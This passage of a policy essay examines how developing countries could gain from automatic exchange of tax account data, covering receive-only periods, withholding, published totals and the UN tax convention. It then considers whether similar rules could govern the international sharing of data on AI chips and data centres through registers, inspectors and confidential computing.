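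Under the Coalition's proposal, Tanzania could put off the reporting law and the portal, but it would still need a treaty, secure systems and staff who can match Ama's record to her tax return. The Coalition asked for relief only from sending data, so the confidentiality assessment would still apply. A data theft in Dar es Salaam would hurt Ama just as much even if Tanzania sent nothing to Jersey. The proposal would therefore do little for a country whose main problem is data security.

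Speaking for the OECD, Pascal Saint-Amans publicly objected that most developing countries were not ready for automatic exchange and did not want it. The Financial Transparency Coalition argued that countries unable to apply the whole standard were the ones that needed a flexible start. That argument is strong for a country that lacks only a reporting law but weak for one whose tax office could not use the data. The Coalition itself quoted Gurbachan Singh, a tax lawyer in Singapore, who thought that countries such as Indonesia might employ tax officers and still lack "a proper tax office". But Indonesia sent data to more than 80 partners in 2025, so a judgement that a country isn't ready can quickly go out of date.

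The general case for reciprocity also counts against the proposal, though only weakly where a country's banks hold few foreign deposits. A more practical problem is how to end the grace period. Morocco and Trinidad and Tobago missed their starting dates by years even though they received no data in the meantime, and a country that was already receiving data would have less reason to hurry. Partners could threaten to stop sending data if the country missed its deadline, but if its banks held little foreign money, the partners would be depriving it of tax revenue to obtain reports of little value.

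No poor country is known to have received CRS data without sending any in return, even in the pilot projects, where the Global Forum's roadmap allowed this for a limited time. Rich states have had more success. The United States comes close to a receive-only arrangement under FATCA. Under the EU's Savings Tax Directive, which applied from 2005, Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg could keep their bank secrecy and send no data for a transitional period, while still receiving data from other members.

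A new annex to the multilateral agreement would need the consent of every authority in it. The standard also lets countries exchange under bilateral agreements, which are the easiest way to try a receive-only period. Tanzania would need only one willing partner, and most respondents to the Global Forum's 2014 survey were at least open to the idea. The Coalition disliked the bilateral option because it feared that rich states would sign with each other and with tax havens and leave small countries out.

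### Sending the money

Many poor countries lack the staff to turn bank data into tax revenue. To get around this, Johannesen's *Harnessing global financial transparency to improve tax enforcement in developing countries* proposes that banks withhold tax from the income they pay into foreigners' accounts and remit it to the owners' home countries. The paper describes this as an addition to the exchange of data, so a country like Tanzania, which has no clearance to receive data, would need a version in which banks remit the tax without sharing the data.

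Suppose Ama's account in Jersey earns $10,000 of interest in a year and Tanzania has chosen a tax rate of 20%. Her bank already knows where she lives from her self-certification. It withholds $2,000 for Tanzania and credits her with the remaining $8,000. Tanzania doesn't need an auditor, matching software or her name to collect the tax.

The bank deducts the same amount whatever Ama earns elsewhere, so Tanzania can't apply its progressive rates, which are higher for people with higher incomes. A credit would restore them. Ama would declare the full $10,000, and the tax authority would work out what she owes at her own rate and subtract the $2,000 the bank had already deducted.

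| Ama's own tax rate | Tax she owes | If the deduction is final | If she declares and claims the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 | She pays $1,000 too much | She gets $1,000 back |
| 20% | $2,000 | She pays the right amount | She owes nothing more |
| 30% | $3,000 | She pays $1,000 too little | She pays another $1,000 |

The credit works only if she declares the income. If her tax rate is 10%, she has a reason to declare it, because she gets money back. If her rate is 30%, she saves $1,000 by not declaring it, and Tanzania can't catch her if it receives no data. A money-only version would therefore refund people who had paid too much and recover little from those who had paid too little. Johannesen would let each country choose its own rate, so Tanzania could set it at 30%, its top rate in this example. Nobody would then gain by hiding interest, but everyone with a lower rate would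 have to file a return to get a refund.

Withholding also leaves the money in the account untaxed. At 4% interest, an account that earns $10,000 a year holds $250,000. If Ama saved that from undeclared consulting fees, she owes $75,000 on them at a 30% tax rate, and withholding $2,000 a year would take more than 37 years to collect as much. The credit doesn't solve this, and she may not claim it because doing so would reveal the account.

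Most capital gains would also go untaxed, because banks don't always know what a customer paid for the shares she sells. If $4,000 of Ama's $10,000 came from gains on shares, the bank could tax only the other $6,000, and Tanzania would receive $1,200. Johannesen says the tax could not easily cover gains unless governments required banks to record purchase prices.

Even so, the sums could matter to a small treasury. A country whose residents earned $40 million a year on their foreign accounts would receive up to $8 million at a 20% rate, without running its own reporting system.

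The EU used such a withholding tax under the Savings Tax Directive, at 15% at first and later 35%. Johannesen attributes the policy's failure to how easily account owners could reorganise their affairs to escape it, not to withholding itself. The CRS closes one escape route by requiring banks to identify the people who control passive companies. Others remain, such as buying a certificate of residence in a country that chooses a zero rate.

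Little new data would be at risk, since Ama's bank holds her details anyway and she would decide whether to show Tanzania a certificate of the tax deducted. Persuading the financial centres would be harder. The multilateral agreement covers only information, so they would need new agreements and laws to collect another country's tax. Johannesen expects banks' extra costs to be modest because they already identify account owners and deduct similar taxes elsewhere. But a centre that taxed Tanzanian depositors would fear losing them to one that didn't, and Tanzania could offer little in return. Tanzania would also have to trust Jersey to pass on the right amount, unless Jersey published how much income its banks had taxed.

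### Publishing totals

A government can publish the total value of the accounts its banks hold for Tanzanians without naming the account holders, so Tanzania would not have to pass an assessment to use the figure. The Tax Justice Network asked for such statistics after the Global Forum published new terms in December 2018 for its reviews of automatic exchange. Those reviews tested whether countries had the right laws and supervised their banks. The Network also wanted governments to show how much information they had collected and exchanged. It argued that this would cost nothing extra, because tax authorities already held the numbers.

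The most useful table would give, for each country of residence, the number of accounts, their total balance and the income paid into them. Suppose tables from ten financial centres together showed 3,000 accounts of Tanzanian residents, worth $400 million and earning $16 million a year. If Tanzanians had declared only $2 million of foreign income, about $14 million would probably be missing from tax returns. At a 25% rate, that is $3.5 million a year in tax, which a finance minister could weigh against the cost of joining the exchange. The government couldn't use these totals to tax individual account holders such as Ama, but it could see which centres held most of the money and seek agreements with those first, or announce a disclosure programme and cite the figures as a warning.

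Totals would also help countries that already take part. If a small state that sells residence permits appeared to have thousands of residents with large accounts in Switzerland, reviewers would have reason to ask whether banks were accepting false claims of residence. Voters could see whether their tax authority used the data it received. The European Commission, whose figures the Tax Justice Network cites, found that in the first year of the EU's exchange of account data, Bulgaria, Slovakia and Malta had not opened the files, and nine states had not used the data. Hackers later stole exchanged data from Bulgaria's tax agency, so account holders there had faced the risk of a leak before the exchange produced any benefit.

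The Tax Justice Network named the United States, Switzerland, Japan, Australia and Argentina as countries that already published similar information. According to the European Commission, EU countries exchanged information on about 8.7 million accounts holding €2.9 trillion. Luxembourg accounted for 17% of the accounts reported and nearly 80% of the money. A French or Polish official can use even this rough breakdown to decide where to look first.

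Countries outside the exchange have a partial substitute. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, collects figures on foreigners' deposits from 49 financial centres. But some centres don't let it publish the figures by depositors' country, as Johannesen explains, and a deposit that Ama held through a Panamanian company would count as Panama's. The figures also leave out shares and bonds. Totals from CRS reports would cover deposits, shares and bonds, and would assign a passive company's accounts to the country where its owner lives.

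However, the reports may not exist for a country like Tanzania, since some banks, such as those in Austria, report only on residents of countries that receive Austrian data. Governments could have each bank report one total for each country outside the exchange, which would be safer than collecting customers' names. Publishers would need to merge or withhold totals that cover very few people. If only one Tanzanian had an account in Liechtenstein, the total would be that person's balance.

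Jersey could publish its figures next year without waiting for a treaty or consensus, so this is the easiest of the proposals to start. But a financial centre may not want the public to know how much money it holds for residents of poor countries.

### New rules at the United Nations

African countries led the push for a United Nations framework convention on international tax cooperation, a treaty that would set general commitments and leave much of the detail to later agreements called protocols. In a 2024 vote on the negotiations, 125 states were in favour, nine (including the United States and Argentina) were against, and 46 (including the European countries) abstained, according to Internazionale's *Un accordo sulle tasse può cambiare il mondo* (2026). The United States left the talks in February 2025, according to *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations* by the campaign network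 Eurodad.

Delegates debated the first full draft of the UN framework convention in New York in August 2026. Tax Justice Network's *Fifth Session Summary Report* (2026) reproduces its Article 11, on exchange of information, much of which was already in the UN's *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (2026) of January. Article 11 would require tax authorities to exchange information relevant to enforcing each other's tax laws, including on types of assets that people may in future use to get around automatic exchange. It doesn't set up its own yearly exchange of account data, but it would allow protocols to add further kinds of information. Campaigners want more, and a catalogue of draft articles from the Global Alliance for Tax Justice (2025) and its allies includes a separate one on automatic exchange.

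The draft only requires states to "take into account" the needs and capacities of developing countries. It doesn't give those countries a right to receive data before they can send it. Another paragraph could work against them, because no state would have to supply information that the receiving state could not obtain under its own laws or in the normal course of its administration. If Tanzania's tax authority had no power to collect bank data in bulk, Jersey could argue that it didn't have to send Tanzania any.

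The UN's older model tax treaty raises the same problem, which a paper for the UN's tax committee partly addressed (UN, 2007). According to the paper, a developed country may not refuse information because a developing country's administration is less capable, and states should judge reciprocity by the effects of the whole treaty, not one article. This reading helps a country with a weak tax office more than one without the necessary law. The South Centre (2023), an organisation of developing countries, argues that the UN model's article on exchange of information is materially identical to the OECD's. Moving the negotiations to the UN therefore doesn't guarantee different rules.

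The confidentiality paragraph is familiar too. A state must keep the information as secret as its own tax data and may show it only to people and bodies that deal with tax. The sending state may also specify safeguards that its own law requires to protect personal data. In 2014 the Tax Justice Network objected to a similar clause in the OECD's model. The article doesn't provide for a shared assessment like the Global Forum's, so without the Forum a small country might have to satisfy each sender separately.

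In August, Austria asked delegates to delete Article 11 because it went beyond a general commitment. Poland, the United Kingdom, Czechia, Italy, France and Norway agreed. Switzerland was willing to keep a separate article if it created no directly binding duties. The United Arab Emirates wanted strong confidentiality safeguards. Saudi Arabia wanted reciprocity, equivalent data protection in every participating country, and a way to review it.

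India and Zambia wanted to keep the article. India said it did not intend to leave the Global Forum, and proposed simpler, more general wording. In the debate on the neighbouring article on administrative assistance, Kenya rejected any duty to conform to existing systems because many UN members had not helped design them. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) reports the same split over both articles. OECD countries asked for the convention to recognise the existing treaty and the Global Forum, and African countries refused.

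Brazil took a position between the two. It said that rules for the about 60 UN members outside the Global Forum would be useful. But it also said that Brazil and others had spent heavily on meeting the Forum's standards, and that many countries would not sign a convention that imposed different ones. It suggested that the convention recommend ways for outsiders to join the existing treaties. This proposal has the best chance of persuading the states that hold the data, but outsiders would still face the conditions that have kept some of them out.

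Article 12, on technical assistance, might help these countries more. The draft mentions financial and material support and help in setting up systems for data analysis and exchange. Money for reporting portals would fill a gap, because many newcomers struggle to buy them and the Global Forum doesn't pay for them. Czechia wanted the text to call such help voluntary.

The sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and is due to end on 10 December. Delegates are working from a revised draft of 16 November, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*. By the end of the second day they had reached Article 6, on taxing very wealthy people, and the same dispute had returned. Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025) reports that Norway, France and Switzerland warned against duplicating existing exchanges, while Nigeria said that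 countries outside those exchanges needed a legal instrument that included them.

Three more sessions on the UN tax convention should follow in the first half of 2027, before a September vote that needs only a simple majority, according to Valori's *Una Cop sulla cooperazione fiscale?*. The African Group also wants the states that ratify the convention to take later decisions by simple majority, according to Pinner's *Africa Wants Majority Voting For Future UN Tax Pact Decisions* (2026). This would matter for a receive-only period, because a single financial centre can now block one under the multilateral agreement.

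A majority can adopt the convention, but it can't make other states ratify it. Tanzania needs data from places such as Switzerland and Jersey, and the United Kingdom, which is responsible for Jersey's international relations, supported deleting Article 11. Poor countries could win a right to receive data without sending any, but the states where the accounts are held could stay out of the convention.

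## Could sensitive data on AI computing power be shared under similar rules?

States that wanted to limit or monitor the largest AI systems would need to know where the computing power is and what its owners use it for. They could borrow some rules from the tax exchange, such as repeated security reviews, but probably not its main bargain, in which any government that passes a security assessment receives full records. The tax assessment protects data mainly from hackers, careless offices and dishonest clerks, but with AI the government receiving the data may itself be an adversary.

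No such agreement is close. In September 2026 the presidents of the United States and China agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Two months later Donald Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС* (2026). Norway and Finland want UN members to work towards an institution that would set standards and help with verification. Norway's prime minister compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Researchers have worked out in some detail what states would have to report.

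### What states would report

A company trains an AI model by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, on large amounts of data. It then runs the finished model for users, which engineers call inference. Both steps need specialised chips, and the most advanced models need thousands of them for months.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the think tank RAND, proposes checking compliance by accounting for advanced AI chips. Electricity has too many other uses, and code takes up too little space for inspectors to find. Companies that own or use thousands of these chips would declare which clusters (groups of chips that work together) they own and what they do with them. The declarations about use would include model weights, training code, training data, and the data the models produce in use.

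The most detailed list of what states might share is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Each state would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. Before starting a training run of more than 10²² operations, a state would have to report it and give inspectors supervised access to the code and data. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations.

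Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre with 20,000 H100 chips and rents them to an American AI developer. The table shows what a register and a report on a training run could contain, and how somebody could misuse each item.

| Information | Invented entry | Possible harm from a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Location | An address near Johor Bahru | A military rival or saboteur learns where to strike |
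| Owner and customer | A Malaysian company; an American developer | A rival learns whose work it could disrupt |
| Type, number and serial numbers of chips | 20,000 H100s | Competitors and rivals can calculate what the site could train |
| Connections between chips | A fast internal network | A rival can tell that the site is suited to training as well as inference |
| Planned training run | 5 × 10²³ operations, starting in March | Competitors learn the developer's plans |
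| Code, data and weights | The files themselves | A thief can copy the product |

From the entry for the number of chips, a reader could also estimate how long the chips would need to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about two years. On the same assumptions, 20,000 would need about 14 hours.

Deciding who may read a register of AI chips would be harder than building one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a register of chip owners and locations as highly feasible within a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes registers as a near-term option, because fewer than two dozen plants could make the most advanced types of chip in 2023.

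### Who would see it

Under the MIRI draft, states would report to a technical body, which would have to pass everything it received or produced, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues reason that neither country would trust the other, so each would insist on doing its own analysis. The two countries would also form the council that governs the agreement, which could invite other states to its discussions and show them sensitive information. Military and intelligence sites could get less intrusive checks.

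*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes much less disclosure. Chip producers and sellers would report transfers to a registry, and allied states would share limited, aggregated information about their data centres and cloud computing. These states would restrict other countries' access to the most advanced chips.

Baker and colleagues want companies to declare how they use AI computing power through technology that shows whether a company complied without exposing its secrets. They leave open which organisation should do the checking.

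All these proposals differ from the tax exchange in whose data is shared. Jersey sends Ghana the records of Ghana's own residents, so Ghana has a natural claim to them. China has no such link to a data centre in Malaysia, and would want the record in order to check on somebody else.

### How a leak would hurt

A leak of Ama's record could lead to fraud or kidnapping, and the harm from a larger breach grows with the number of people in the database. A chip register would name very few people, but a leak of a single entry could affect a whole country or company.

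Baker and colleagues treat declarations about use as the most sensitive, because model weights and algorithms are an AI company's core intellectual property and give whoever holds them a direct economic advantage. They consider declarations of ownership less sensitive. They concede that an adversary could use these to choose military targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk. Scher and colleagues cite a similar precedent, a classified agreement on coordinates and site diagrams under the 1991 START I arms treaty.

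The precedent is weaker for a country like Malaysia because, unlike the superpowers, it could not retaliate if another country used the coordinates for an attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. A host could therefore suffer an attack meant to hurt its American tenant.

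The MIRI draft would add another danger for hosts. If there were credible evidence that a state was developing superintelligence, other parties could, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware. The draft presents it as an advantage that chips in declared sites are easier to watch and disable. The register would therefore be partly a target list by design, and a host would have to trust the United States and China to judge the evidence honestly.

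Still, the location of a very large data centre is hardly a secret. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, while sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A leak about the invented site in Johor would mainly reveal its chips, customer and training plans. A leak about a small site could also reveal that the site exists.

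A breach of an AI inspectorate might also harm private individuals by exposing their data. Scher and colleagues note that training data can include health records and even banking data covered by secrecy laws.

### Which tax rules would still work

Assessing a recipient's security before it gets the data would still protect the data from outside thieves, and any body holding chip registers should meet the same standards as a tax office. But an assessment can't establish what a government intends to do with the data. A hostile state's intelligence service would probably pass, because it has strong security and strict rules about who may read what. It would then use the register to plan an attack without breaking those rules.

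The assessment would also be harder to carry out. A tax authority can let foreign experts examine how it controls its passwords, but chip data might well be analysed by a defence ministry or intelligence agency, which would be unlikely to allow this. States could avoid the problem by giving the data to a common inspectorate and assessing the inspectorate instead.

Repeated reviews would also suit data on AI computing power, but they would have to be more frequent. In the tax system, several years could pass between a country's first assessment and its second. AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), so inspection methods would need constant revision. Reviewers would have to examine the meters and chips that produce the evidence as well as the office that stores it.

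Suspending the exchange would lose most of its value if the data covered AI chips. After the theft in Bulgaria, partners withheld the next year's bank records, so the thieves at least got no new ones. But a rival that has received one chip register knows where the buildings are, and the owners can't move them. Later registers would add only what had changed. Suspension could still discipline a careless recipient that wanted those updates, but it would do little against a government that already had the information it wanted.

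Suspension could also cause an AI agreement to collapse. When Switzerland stopped sending data to Bulgaria, Bulgaria risked losing some tax revenue. But if the United States stopped reporting its chips to China, China could no longer check that the Americans were keeping to the limits, and might abandon them. An AI agreement would need another way to check compliance during a suspension, such as inspectors who stay on site. The MIRI draft goes further and requires owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify.

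Send-only status would be simple to copy. Under the MIRI draft, almost every country would have this status in practice, since only the United States and China are sure to receive everything. The status would be harder to justify than it is in tax, because a country like Malaysia would forgo the means to check whether the two strongest AI powers were keeping their promises, whereas the Cayman Islands forgo account data they have no use for.

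The duty to exchange with every interested partner that passes the test would be the rule least likely to carry over. It protects poor countries in the tax system, but no state is likely to share details of its data centres just because the recipient passed a test that can't detect hostile intentions, so governments would go back to choosing their partners.

*US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reports that on 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan, Qatar, Singapore and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The declaration doesn't set up a shared chip register, but its signatories would be natural candidates to join one. They could exchange detailed data with less fear of misuse, but they would learn least about the countries they most want to check, such as China, which didn't sign.

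### Giving the data to inspectors

The IAEA avoids having to decide which governments to trust with raw data by having its own inspectors collect and evaluate information about nuclear sites. The agency then draws a conclusion about each state that has a safeguards agreement and reports these conclusions to its Board of Governors every year, according to IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*. The public gets less than the Board. In 2019 the agency asked the Board to take note of the full report for 2018 but to authorise the release of only the overall statement with its background and summary, according to IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019).

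Under a similar arrangement, Malaysia would report its chips to an inspectorate, and China would learn only that the inspectors had found nothing wrong. Malaysia would not have to worry about China's data security or intentions if it trusted the inspectorate. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA's agreements require it to take every precaution to protect industrial secrets, and its staff face criminal penalties for leaks. But a breach at a single inspectorate could expose every declared data centre, whereas a breach at one tax authority exposes only part of the exchanged data.

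Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for a centre at Uppsala University, compared 99 ways of verifying compliance in 33 arms control treaties. Inspectors from an international institution carried out the verification in 47.4% of the multilateral cases but only 4.9% of the bilateral ones. The researchers argue that two states can inspect each other, but that hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate and governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. A similar argument supports the Global Forum's shared assessment. For AI, the researchers recommend a new organisation that would mainly monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services remotely, and would visit sites where something looks wrong.

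The comparison with nuclear and chemical weapons has limits. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Hiring them would also be expensive, since arms control inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

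The number of sites would be another problem. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. If an AI agreement covered every data centre that draws more than one megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s, it could include thousands or tens of thousands of sites. At 3,000 visits a year, inspectors would reach each of 10,000 sites about once every three years. They would have to rely on remote monitoring or cover only much larger sites.

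Inspectors also need the host country's permission. By September 2026 the IAEA had done almost no verification on the ground in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar*. An agency that shares only its conclusions has little to offer its members when it can no longer reach any, and governments then rely on their own intelligence.

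This is a good reason to doubt that the United States or China would accept conclusions alone. The MIRI draft contains a useful compromise for the most sensitive material. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each monitored training run at the site, but they could not remove data or storage devices. If states applied the same rule to the register's most sensitive entries, they would have far fewer files to protect abroad. Inspectors could still remember an address, so the rule would protect code and weights better than locations.

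### Proving a fact without showing the data

A computer could read some of the data in place of inspectors and release only the result. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools of this kind could make AI rules credible without forcing states or firms to reveal their secrets.

The most developed method is confidential computing, a security feature that several chip designers have built or announced. Both parties first examine a program's code, then encrypt their data so that only that program can open it. The hardware runs the program, prevents anyone from looking inside, and signs the result. An inspector could learn that a model had passed a safety test without seeing its weights, and the developer would not see the test questions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) reports that researchers have built a prototype of such a test. Baker and colleagues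 describe a pilot by the UK AI Security Institute with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how a similar check could work for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The method relies on hashes, or digital fingerprints, recorded during the training. To check part of the training, a protected processor loads the saved state of the model and returns a fail if its hash doesn't match the recorded one. It then repeats the calculation and returns a fail if the relative difference between the new output *ŷ* and the recorded output *y*, ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖ / ‖*y*‖, exceeds a set tolerance. It also checks the updates to the weights. The auditor sees only "pass" or "fail".

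Cryptographic proofs could also replace some of the trust in hardware. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time for proving that a model produced a given output from minutes to milliseconds. The method doesn't cover training, which matters more for a limit on new models. The paper also describes a protocol that needs less computation, in which two servers run the same model and a referee settles any disagreement. It works if at least one server is honest. The United States and China are unlikely to conspire with each other, so each could run a server, but both would need a copy of the model, which the developer wants to keep secret.

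All these checks apply to work that a company has declared. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors must also rule out undeclared work in known data centres and look for hidden data centres.

Power meters could help find undeclared work at known sites. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a meter outside the chips can detect training hidden in a workload declared as inference, if the chips train in sync. Over a long run, the test caught most attempts within a day. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the electric current of a single NVIDIA H200 chip for the same purpose. A meter reveals very little about a model, so it is easier for a company to accept.

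A day may be too long in some cases. The site in Johor could pass 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours if it used all its chips, though such a large switch should be easier to notice. If it hid the training on a tenth of its chips, it would need about six days, and the meter would probably detect it.

No proof can show that a country has no secret data centre. To look for one, inspectors would need chip sales records, satellite images, intelligence and whistleblowers, and much of this evidence is at least as sensitive as the register.

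Rival states also have to trust the equipment that does the checking. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by recording fingerprints of all traffic into and out of a cluster, without using a processor that both sides must trust. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round most technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. They also think current confidential computing is probably open to hacking. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

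Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One option is to install special-purpose hardware and build a data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse the secret data. States could therefore test these methods in 2026, but a treaty between rivals could not yet depend on them.

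### Who would be shut out

A country that fails a test for AI data could lose access to advanced chips, whereas failing the tax assessment means losing tax revenue. Under the MIRI draft, members would normally approve chip sales to each other and refuse sales to outsiders. The proposed club of allies would use access to advanced chips in a similar way.

The United States already controls access to advanced AI chips without any test. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the US government announced on 16 November 2026 that exporters would need a licence to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. Singapore had become a partner by signing the supply chain declaration the day before, but the controls still applied to it.

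The United States could use these licences much as it uses the 30% tax under FATCA. Foreign data centres might report their tenants because they need American chips, and the United States would not have to offer equal data in return. This could produce a register quickly, but the data centres would comply only as long as they had no other supplier. Scher and colleagues note that China is building up its own chip industry.

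Excluding hosts that fail the test would also weaken verification. If the members excluded Malaysia because it couldn't protect a register, inspectors would know less about a country that already has thousands of advanced chips. A developer that wanted to avoid inspection would have a reason to rent chips there. The members could ban further sales to Malaysia, but the chips already there would keep working for years.

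The rules should therefore separate permission to host chips from permission to see other countries' data. A host with weak security could let the inspectorate install its own meters and keep the records itself, so that the government held little data that a breach could expose. The host could store the remaining data in one highly protected room, as the Global Forum advises small tax authorities to do. It would not need to pass a demanding security test, because it would receive only conclusions.

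Hosts would still want a say in the rules. In the tax exchange, even small members can block changes to the multilateral agreement. Under the MIRI draft, the governing council could amend the treaty alone, and its first members would be the United States and China. A government that supplied details of its data centres but couldn't vote or see the evidence would have good reason to leave the treaty if another supplier offered it chips without inspections.
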